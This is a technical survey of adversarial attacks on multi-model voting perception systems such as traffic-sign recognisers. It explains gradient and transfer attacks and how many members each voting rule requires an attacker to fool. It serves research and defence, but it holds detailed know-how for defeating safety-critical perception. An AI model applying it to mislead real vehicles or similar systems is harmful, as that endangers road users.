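# Joint adversarial attacks on majority-voting and N-version perception

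## Redundant classifiers and adversarial inputs

A redundant perception system runs several image classifiers, called members, on the same scene and passes their outputs to a voter, the rule that combines them into one system output. Designers propose such systems for tasks like driving, where one misread road sign could cause a crash, because the other members should outvote one that errs. But an attacker can optimise one input against several members and the voter together (a joint attack), or craft an input on one model and hope that it misleads the rest (a transfer attack). How well voting withstands either attack is a question for both fault-tolerant software and the study of adversarial examples, two fields that developed separately.

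### N-version programming and N-variant systems

Voting among separately built versions began as a remedy for software bugs. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification. The versions all run on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs to find an answer they agree on. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, dates his group's work on the method to 1975 and explains why the teams have to be separate. Running identical computers in parallel can protect against random hardware failures, but identical programs share every bug, so only different programs can correct each other.

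The IEC, which publishes international electrical standards, requires at least three versions and says the whole unit fails if no majority exists. A system with two versions can detect a disagreement but cannot resolve it. Detection is enough where a safe state exists. For example, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Swedish railway software that turns the signals red whenever the outputs of its two programs differ.

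The expected gain in reliability depends on versions failing independently. If they do, and each of N versions fails on a small share p of inputs, all N fail together on about p^N of inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 by running 27 student-written versions of an anti-missile program on a million random inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 of them, but only about 126 such cases would be expected from the versions' individual failure rates if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued further that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Cost also kept the method mostly inside safety-critical industries, though according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026),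 language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with them again.

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) uses redundancy to detect attacks. The system copies each incoming request to two or more variants of one server program, and a monitor intervenes as soon as the variants behave differently. An automatic tool produces the variants and makes them differ in one chosen respect. In the simplest case, one variant uses only memory addresses whose leading bit is 0, and the other uses only addresses whose leading bit is 1. Ordinary requests never specify an address, so both variants treat them alike. If an attack writes to a fixed address, that address is invalid in one of the variants, which crashes and reveals the attack.

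The attacker therefore has to compromise every variant with the same input, and no such input exists for this class of attack. Full knowledge of the variants doesn't help the attacker, because the design doesn't rely on secrets. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that relies only on relative addresses gets past this pair of variants, and that stopping an attack may mean shutting down the service. Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues later applied the same approach to attacks that corrupt data in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*.

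N-version machine learning applies the idea to trained models. Several models, built or trained differently, do the same task, and a voter combines their outputs. Machida described two-version and three-version designs in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019). In a three-version traffic-sign recogniser, for example, models A, B and C are trained with different algorithms or on different data. They receive the same camera image, and the voter reports the label that at least two of them output. If A and B output "stop" and C outputs "speed limit 80", the voter reports "stop" and the car stops.

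This recogniser is easier to attack than an N-variant server for two reasons. Ordinary training gives image classifiers no equivalent of the leading address bit, so a single picture could mislead all three. The server's monitor also reacts to any divergence, whereas a majority voter accepts any answer that two members agree on, so the attacker needs to mislead only two. Some designs close part of that gap. *n-ML* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2019) proposes a system that treats an image as adversarial when too few members agree on its classification.

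### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The best-known case is an altered photograph of a panda that the GoogLeNet network labelled a gibbon. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the alteration by shifting the pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

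To say how much change an attacker may make, researchers treat an image x as a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of n numbers, whose size must not exceed a perturbation budget ε. Two measures of size are common:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. An L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by a little.
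- The L2 norm is the ordinary length √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). An L2 budget lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot, at the price of leaving the others nearly untouched.

Most of the measurements come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the usual L∞ limit ε on a perturbation is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation of L2 length (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, so the same ε allows much larger perturbations under L∞ than under L2.

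Attacks work on the numbers inside the classifier more than on its final label. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and its label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Suppose member A gives a stop sign the logits 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit 80" and 0 for "yield". The probability of "stop" is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If a perturbation moves the logits to 2, 3 and 0, the label changes to "speed limit 80", the probability of "stop" drops to 0.26 and the loss rises to 1.35. An attacker adjusts the image to raise this loss, without changing the weights, which were trained to lower it.

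### Gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ L the gradient, a list of n numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each number in the image rises. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the gradient by backpropagation (the procedure also used in training), keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every number in the image by ε in that direction. The attacker then clips any values outside the valid range from 0 to 1. Keeping only the signs makes sense under an L∞ budget because each number may move by up to ε independently of the others, so even numbers with small gradient entries can move the full amount. To obtain a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and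 subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents this variant alongside the original.

This crude method works because many tiny changes add up. For a linear model with n inputs and weights wᵢ, a perturbation δ shifts the output by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. If the weights have average magnitude m and every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel; if all the weights had magnitude 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and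 the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. They also reported that averaging several models did little to reduce vulnerability, and that models with different architectures often misclassified the same adversarial example.

The linear picture holds only close to the starting image, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

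xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The attacker first picks a random starting point x₀ within the budget around the original image. Each round moves every pixel value by a step size α, smaller than ε, in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, Proj, then brings the result back inside the budget, which for the L∞ norm means clipping. For example, if a pixel value is 0.500 and ε = 0.031, the permitted range is 0.469 to 0.531. From a random start at 0.512 with α = 0.01, two upward steps reach 0.532, and the projection returns the value to 0.531. Sharif and colleagues give 20 to 100 rounds as typical. As with FGSM, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.

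Any such attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. No attack is sure to find that perturbation, so in practice researchers report the share that survives a stated attack, which may be high only because the attack is weak. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, a technique known as adversarial training, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This shows only that the trained network's worst-case error was at least 17.9%.

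A weak attack can also make a model seem more robust against attackers who have its weights than against attackers who do not. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that researchers found this in models trained on FGSM examples. Having the weights cannot make an attacker weaker, because someone with them can do everything that someone without them can. The apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Training had made the gradient near each image a poor guide, so attacks that followed it failed, while adversarial examples crafted on a different model still worked.

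AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks meant to catch such cases. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a search for the nearest point at which the label changes, and a random search that needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier in the study by Sharif and colleagues labelled 95.38% of unaltered images correctly. By comparison, the best single model in the main three-model ensemble of Devvrit and colleagues, trained for robustness with a method named MART, labelled only 54.86% correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

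Even a strong set of standard attacks may test a particular defence poorly. Voting is difficult to attack with standard methods because a count of labels has no useful gradient to follow. Researchers therefore also want an adaptive attack, which is designed for the defence under test. Devvrit and colleagues list three earlier ensemble defences that looked robust in their original papers but failed when other researchers attacked them more carefully.

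### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on how much the attacker knows, and Sharif and colleagues distinguish three levels. Applied to the sign recogniser, they come out as follows:

| Level | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No weights, and no idea that a defence exists | Craft a picture on ordinary sign classifiers and try it on the car |
| Grey-box | No weights, but knowledge that the system votes and how its makers trained the members | Train a similar three-member system and craft the picture on that |
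| White-box | The weights of A, B and C and the voting rule | Compute gradients through the real members and adapt the attack to the vote |

Many authors also apply "black-box" to an attacker who queries the real system and learns from its answers. Sharif and colleagues left out that attacker because they considered such attacks generally weaker than white-box ones.

There are two reasons to assume white-box access, although it may seem to credit an attacker who plans to put a sticker on a stop sign with too much knowledge. The first is the argument Cox and colleagues made about software, that secrets leak through side channels or insiders, and a defence that depends on a secret fails once the secret is out. The second is that robust accuracy measured under this assumption comes closest to the worst case.

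Multiplying error rates, as in N-version programming, does not work for adversarial inputs. If A, B and C each misread 5% of ordinary signs, independently, at least two of them are wrong on about 0.7% of images (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). That figure applies to randomly drawn images, but an attacker chooses the image. The attack succeeds if some image within ε of the original stop sign image misleads enough members and the attacker can find it. The members' error rates on ordinary images don't determine whether either condition holds.

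## What each voting rule requires of an attacker

The number of members an attacker must mislead depends on the voting rule and the attacker's goal. The least ambitious goal is denial, which means stopping the system from giving the correct label. Under a majority vote, the attacker does this by taking the majority away from that label. A more ambitious goal is to make the system output a wrong label, either any wrong label or a specific one, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. Denial doesn't always produce a wrong label, because many voting systems can abstain by outputting no label.

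### The rules

Suppose n members classify an image whose correct label is y, and let k(c) be the number of members that output label c. The common rules are:

- A strict majority vote outputs c if k(c) ≥ ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If no label gets that many votes, it abstains.
- A plurality vote outputs the label with the most votes, so k(c) > k(j) for every other label j. On a tie it either abstains or applies a tie-break.
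- A threshold vote outputs the most common label if at least τ members chose it, and otherwise abstains. Sharif and colleagues use this rule with τ anywhere from a bare majority up to n. Unanimity is the case τ = n.
- A weighted hard vote gives each member i a positive weight wᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1. It outputs the label whose supporters have the largest total weight.
- A soft vote outputs the label with the largest sum Σ pᵢ(c), where pᵢ(c) is the probability that member i gives to label c. Some versions multiply each probability by a weight, and others add logits instead.
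- Random selection draws one member, choosing member i with probability qᵢ, and outputs that member's label.

Papers use "majority vote" for different rules. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) requires more than half of the members to agree. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for picking the label with the most votes. With three members, the rules differ only when all three choose different labels, because a label needs two votes to lead. With five members, a label can lead with two votes if the other three members all choose different labels.

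### How many members, and whether they must agree

The table assumes that every member reads the unaltered image correctly. Each entry is the smallest number of members the attacker has to fool.

| Rule | Denial, three members | Wrong output, three members | Denial, five members | Wrong output, five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict majority | 2 | 2 on the same label | 3 | 3 on the same label |
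| Plurality, abstaining on ties | 2 | 2 on the same label | 3 if two of them agree, otherwise 4 | 3 on the same label, or 4 if one wrong label leads |
| Threshold of four | n/a | n/a | 2 | 4 on the same label |
| Unanimity | 1 | 3 on the same label | 1 | 5 on the same label |
| Weighted hard vote, all weights below ½ | 2 | 2 on the same label, or the heaviest and any other | 2 or 3, depending on the weights | 2 or 3, depending on the weights |
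| Weighted hard vote, one weight above ½ | 1, the heaviest | 1, the heaviest | 1, the heaviest | 1, the heaviest |
| Soft vote | 1 to 3, depending on the scores | 1 to 3, depending on the scores | 1 to 5, depending on the scores | 1 to 5, depending on the scores |
| Random selection | 1 for a chance, 3 for certainty | 1 for a chance, 3 for certainty | 1 for a chance, 5 for certainty | 1 for a chance, 5 for certainty |

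To force a chosen wrong output, the attacker must fool as many members as for any wrong output, but must also make them agree on a label fixed in advance. That can be much harder, since the perturbation that most easily fools member A may make it output "yield" while member B outputs "speed limit 80". If member C still outputs "stop", the votes split three ways and a strict majority vote abstains, so the attacker has achieved denial but no wrong output.

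An attack that only lowers the probability of the correct label tends to scatter votes like this. Sharif and colleagues therefore aimed a separate attack at every wrong label and checked whether any of them made enough members agree. That takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 42 on GTSRB, whereas an attacker with one chosen label needs only one.

With five members, the choice between strict majority and plurality starts to matter. Suppose the attacker fools three members into three different labels, leaving two votes for "stop". A strict majority vote abstains, but a plurality vote still outputs "stop". If the attacker then fools a fourth member into outputting "speed limit 80", which one of the first three already outputs, that label has two votes and every other label has one. Plurality now wrongly outputs "speed limit 80", while strict majority still abstains.

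In a vote with n members and threshold τ, an attacker must fool n − τ + 1 members to cause denial, or make τ members agree on a wrong output. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so if the threshold rises by one, the attacker needs one more member for a wrong output and one fewer for denial. An even number of members has a similar effect under strict majority. With four members, the attacker can cause denial by fooling two but needs three for a wrong output.

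*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) proposes that the system abstain unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the two leading labels were equally likely to win. This rule suits large ensembles better than small ones. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the system would abstain even on a vote of five to none, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

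### Unanimity and forced abstention

Unanimity gives the strongest protection against wrong outputs, because the system can output a wrong label only if all three members agree on it. If A reads "speed limit 80" while B and C read "stop", the system abstains. But an attacker can force that abstention with an ordinary attack on one member, and can choose the member that is easiest to fool.

Systems that require unanimity also abstain when nobody is attacking them. Sharif and colleagues calculate that five members with 95% accuracy and independent errors would all be right on only 77% of ordinary images. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured the effect for pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers. Two convolutional networks that differed only in numerical precision misread 0.42% and 0.49% of the test digits on their own. As a pair,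 they agreed on a wrong digit 0.21% of the time and disagreed 0.46% of the time. The vote halved the errors at best, whereas independent failures would have left both networks wrong on only about 0.002% of digits. Pairing the first network with a less accurate one of a different design reduced agreed errors only slightly, to 0.19%, and raised disagreements to 1.58%.

Abstention may be a safe result for a railway signal that can turn red, but a moving vehicle has no such simple default. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres a second, so if a sign becomes legible at 40 metres, the vehicle passes it in under three seconds. A perturbation on the sign itself may keep one member in disagreement for that whole time. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) lists "failure to produce any output" among the failures of a sign recogniser,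 because the vehicle might then not respond to a crucial sign. Failing to respond to a stop sign can be as dangerous as misreading it.

Stopping the car whenever the members disagree is not obviously better, because it can cause a rear-end collision and lets anyone with a suitable sticker halt traffic. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) reports that a perception error could halt its simulated driving agent even without an attacker. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) has the voter skip a decision when only two members are working and they disagree, and notes that safety-critical systems usually limit consecutive skips. The designer still has to decide what happens at that limit, and an attacker who can sustain a disagreement can make the system reach it.

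Many published robustness figures don't count forced abstention as a successful attack. Rathbun and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system outputs a wrong label without flagging the image as adversarial. Under that definition, letting their defence abstain raised its robustness on CIFAR-10 from 63% to 82.31%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 96.2% to 82.9%. They note that a system that always abstained would score 100% for robustness and be useless. Jonas and Evans likewise define a majority vote as robust if no permitted perturbation gives a wrong label a majority, so a vote can count as robust on an image even if an attacker can easily force the system to abstain.

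Object detectors draw labelled boxes around the things they find, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three ways to merge the boxes from N detectors. The affirmative rule keeps a box if any detector reports it, the consensus rule if at least N/2 do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. To hide a pedestrian from a system with three detectors, an attacker has to fool all three under the affirmative rule, two under the consensus rule and one under the unanimous rule. To add a false pedestrian, the attacker has to fool one, two or three detectors under the same three rules, and when more than one is needed, their false boxes have to overlap. When one fooled detector removes a real pedestrian under the unanimous rule, the planner receives no sign that the detectors disagreed.

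### Ties and fallbacks

Breaking ties avoids some abstentions but lets through wrong outputs that abstention would have blocked. Devvrit and colleagues break ties arbitrarily. If a three-member system picks at random among "speed limit 80", "yield" and "stop", it outputs a wrong label two times in three, although no two members agree. A fixed order is worse against an attacker who knows it. If the voter takes the first label alphabetically, these votes always produce "speed limit 80".

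A system can also fall back on one named member whenever there is no majority. Suppose that member is A, and the attacker makes A output "speed limit 80" and B output "yield", while C still outputs "stop". The system then outputs "speed limit 80". The attacker still has to fool two members, but only A has to output the attacker's chosen label. With five members, the attacker has to fool A and any two others. The fallback does help if the attacker fools B and C into different labels, because the system then outputs A's "stop". The choice of fallback member therefore matters a good deal, and Gao and colleagues chose AlexNet, the least accurate of their three.

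The voting rule can also depend on how many members are working. In the design by Wen and colleagues, the voter requires two matching outputs when two or three members are working, but accepts a single output when only one is. An attacker who can disable all but one member by other means, such as a software exploit, then needs to fool only that classifier.

### Weights

In a three-member weighted hard vote with every weight below one half, any two members that agree outweigh the third. Suppose the weights are 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. If the attacker makes B and C output the same wrong label, that label wins by 0.55 to 0.45, just as it would win an unweighted vote. The weights change the result only when all three members disagree. A's label then wins with 0.45, so the heaviest member acts as the fallback even if the designer never specified one.

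In a weighted hard vote, a member with more than half the total weight always decides the output. If classifiers A, B and C have weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, fooling A alone produces the wrong label by 0.55 to 0.45, while fooling both B and C does not change the output. Attacking this system is therefore the same as attacking A. Gao and colleagues gave one member a weight of 0.573, so that member alone decides their weighted hard vote.

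A five-member weighted vote can lose much of its redundancy even if no single weight exceeds one half. If the weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the two heaviest members together hold 0.55. An attacker who makes both output the same wrong label wins even if the other three are correct. Fooling just the three lightest would fail because their weights total 0.45.

### Soft votes

In a soft vote, one very confident member can outvote two hesitant ones. Suppose the members give these probabilities for an altered stop sign:

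| Member | Stop | Speed limit 80 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.07 | 1.79 | 0.14 |

A hard vote would output "stop" by two votes to one, but the soft vote outputs "speed limit 80". The attacker has changed only A's label, while lowering B's and C's confidence in "stop". In a hard vote, lowering their confidence would not have helped the attacker until B or C changed its label.

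The attacker has to fool at least one member, because if every member gives "stop" its highest probability, "stop" also has the highest sum. The wrong label t beats the correct label y when Σ (pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(y)) > 0. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, A can contribute at most 1 to this sum. If B and C had each given "stop" 0.94 and "speed limit 80" 0.05, they would have contributed −0.89 each, outweighing A's +0.95. In a five-member system, A's +0.95 could outweigh the other four members only if they favoured "stop" by less than about 0.24 each on average.

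Confidence can also help the defender. If A and B each give "speed limit 80" 0.50 and "stop" 0.45, while C gives "stop" 0.95 and "speed limit 80" 0.03, a hard vote outputs the wrong label but a soft vote keeps "stop". In a weighted soft vote, confident members can also outvote a heavily weighted one. With weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 for A, B and C, if B and C each score "stop" 0.90 above the wrong label, A must score the wrong label more than about 0.74 above "stop" for it to win. An attacker who makes every member score the same wrong label highest defeats either kind of soft vote.

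Adding logits removes the limit on what one member can contribute. Suppose A gives "speed limit 80" a logit of 20 and "stop" a logit of 2, while B gives them 2 and 8, and C gives them 1 and 9. B and C are each over 99% sure of "stop", so adding probabilities would favour "stop" by about 2 to 1, but adding logits favours "speed limit 80" by 23 to 19.

Devvrit and colleagues found this happening in a three-model CIFAR-10 ensemble that added logits. Its robust accuracy was 51.9%, below that of its best member attacked alone. On adversarial images crafted against the sum, two members were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time, and its logits pulled the total towards the wrong class. A majority vote of the same three models had a robust accuracy of about 57%. The two results aren't quite comparable, because the systems faced different attacks and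 a vote is harder to attack well. The gap was smaller for models of nearly equal robustness, where the best sum of logits reached 57.9% and the best majority vote 59.17%.

### Random selection

Under random selection, if the system picks each member equally often, the attacker's chance of causing a wrong output equals the fraction of members fooled. Fooling one of three members gives a one-in-three chance, and fooling two of five gives a 40% chance. The fooled members don't have to agree, but if the attacker wants a specific label, only the members that output that label count. *ATHENA* (2020) uses random selection as a baseline for its voting rules because the expected performance of random selection is the average of the members' performance.

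Under random selection, an attacker must fool every member to be certain of causing a misreading, but may not need certainty on a single image. Suppose a car picks one of its three members with equal probability for each of ten images of a sign, and the attack fools one member on every image. The chance of at least one misreading is then 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. Whether one misreading matters depends on how the car combines successive images. The selection probabilities don't have to be equal, and Rathbun and colleagues compute them by treating the choice as a game between attacker and defender.

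## Attacks crafted on one member and carried over to the others

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image without considering the vote. An attacker who has only member A's weights runs PGD or a similar method against A and hopes that B or C also misreads the image. An attacker with no member's weights uses a stand-in, another model for the same task that the attacker trains or downloads.

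Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe two ways to train a stand-in. The attacker can train it on the target's training data or similar data, which requires no queries to the target. An attacker who can query the target can instead send it chosen images and train the stand-in on its answers, so that the stand-in also copies the target's mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

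### Why one perturbation fools several models

FGSM perturbs a linear classifier's input according to the signs of its weights, so two linear classifiers with similar weights have similar adversarial examples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two linear classifiers that learned similar weights when trained to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST. Training members on different subsets of the data therefore doesn't guarantee that they have different weaknesses.

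Some transfer comes from the data itself. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) shifted each test digit by an L2 length of 4 along the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. The attack uses no model, yet it cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

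They also counted how many different directions work. If the best possible step of length ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and fooling the model takes a rise of γ, then up to (ε‖g‖/γ)² mutually perpendicular steps of that length will each fool it. For example, if the best step raises the loss five times as much as necessary, there are 25 such directions. The formula treats the loss as linear, so the researchers tested the directions on real networks:

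| MNIST networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

The counts are averages per image. The perturbations had an L2 length of up to 5, which is large for MNIST. A perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 0.18, whereas 8/255 is about 0.03.

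A perturbation of that size goes well past the source's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. In another test, Tramèr and colleagues found that the source's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to keep a perturbation of length 5 from crossing both boundaries.

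Attacks can transfer between larger networks even when their gradients are not similar. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and found their gradients almost perpendicular to one another. In the plotted example, however, the regions in which the five networks still classified the image correctly had similar outlines. An image pushed far enough along one network's gradient can therefore leave all five regions, even though the first small step has little effect on the other four networks' outputs.

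### Any wrong label transfers far more often than a chosen one

The same study measured transfer between the five convolutional networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). The researchers chose 100 images that every network classified correctly, crafted adversarial versions on one network and tested them on the other four.

When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, the other networks still classified 5% to 39% of the images correctly, depending on the pair. When the attacker wanted a specific label, the source network output it every time, but the other networks output it on only 0% to 4% of the images.

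The perturbations were again large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness steps out of 255, compared with at most 8 under an L∞ budget of 8/255. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 could fool the source but transferred poorly.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because they must produce a specific wrong label rather than any wrong label. Liu and colleagues took one image and mapped the labels that different networks assigned to points in a plane through it, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. No network output more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in that plane, so the plane contained no targeted adversarial example for most labels.

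Transfer to any wrong label can help an attacker deny the vote a correct majority, while transfer to a chosen label can help make the vote output that label. Fooled members also sometimes agree on a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. As the image moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as "orange", though their labels diverged further out. Members with similar architectures could therefore produce a majority for a wrong label even when the attack doesn't target it.

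### Crafting on several stand-ins

An image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. Liu and colleagues tested this by holding out each network in turn and crafting images on the other four, using a loss computed from their averaged probabilities. The held-out network output the attacker's chosen label on 11% to 46% of the images, compared with at most 4% when the images were crafted on a single network. When the attack needed only to cause any wrong label, the held-out network classified at most 6% of the images correctly, even though the perturbations were smaller than in the single-network test.

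They then sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose models and training data they knew nothing about. They subjectively judged its labels to be close to the target for 18% of the images crafted on four networks and 2% of those crafted on VGG-16 alone.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group despite the names, later used many more stand-ins in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, up to 64 image classifiers, with ε = 8/255. They fitted the targeted success rate as α log T + C, where T is the number of stand-ins and α and C depend on the target model and label. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, until the rate nears 100%. When T was small, the rate varied a lot depending on which models they picked.

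Simply averaging the gradients of that many models works badly, because the gradients point in such different directions that they largely cancel and the image stops changing. The study avoided this with methods that steer the attack towards directions on which the gradients agree.

Extra stand-ins also take more time and memory, but using only some of them at each step reduces both with little loss of success. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack that used four stand-ins at every step took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB of memory, and fooled eight other models 45.2% of the time on average. Using two of the four at each step, and changing which two, took 3.1 minutes and 11.2 GB and succeeded 44.4% of the time.

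### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A designer might expect mixing architectures to give more protection. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with 1,000 images and ε = 16/255. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others.

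| Crafted on | Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| ViT | TGR | 57.9 | 80.3 | 99.8 | 75.1 |
| ViT | LL2S | 76.8 | 90.1 | 99.3 | 92.7 |
| Four convolutional networks | Plain averaging | 99.4 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 65.3 |

I-FGSM is PGD without the random start. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the average direction of earlier steps. OPS computes its gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the problem, which helps it avoid perturbations that work only on the source model. TGR and LL2S are designed for transformers.

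Mixing architectures looks like a strong defence against the simpler attacks. MI-FGSM images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 four times as often as they fooled ViT. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) reports a similar gap for seven attacks crafted on ResNet-18, which fooled another convolutional network on 58% to 87% of images and a vision transformer on 14% to 34%. But OPS nearly closes the gap while using a single source network and the same budget as MI-FGSM. A low transfer rate between two members may therefore be due more to the attack than to differences between the members.

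Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that every attack it tried transferred much less well from the convolutional Inception-v3 to a vision transformer than in the other direction. If only one member's weights are likely to leak, the risk to the others therefore depends on which member it is. Attacks also transfer readily between transformers. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

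Targeted transfer has improved since 2016 but remains less reliable than untargeted transfer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, L2T, the best targeted attack crafted on ResNet-50, made VGG-16 output the chosen label on 80.5% of images, Swin on 84.3% and ViT on 41.5%. Results for the same method can differ widely between studies. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that its method, combined with an existing attack, averaged only 1.0% to 7.7% targeted success against three transformers, while the 2026 benchmark reports 23.0% for the same method against ViT alone.

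### From transfer rates to the vote's failure rate

Studies usually report transfer for pairs of models, but a vote depends on what all the members do with the same image. Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs of stop signs so that they read as "speed limit 80", crafting one version of each photograph on each member. These invented figures give the number of images on which each member outputs "speed limit 80":

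| Crafted on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 35 | 25 | 100 |

Take the images crafted on A. A misreads all of them, so a majority vote fails whenever B or C also outputs "speed limit 80". The first row can't settle how often that happens, because it doesn't show whether B and C fail on the same images. The evaluator has to record all three outputs for each image and count the combinations. Suppose the count comes out like this, with the remaining members still reading "stop":

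| Members that output "speed limit 80" | Images | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 55 | stop | abstains |
| A and B | 15 | speed limit 80 | abstains |
| A and C | 5 | speed limit 80 | abstains |
| A, B and C | 25 | speed limit 80 | speed limit 80 |

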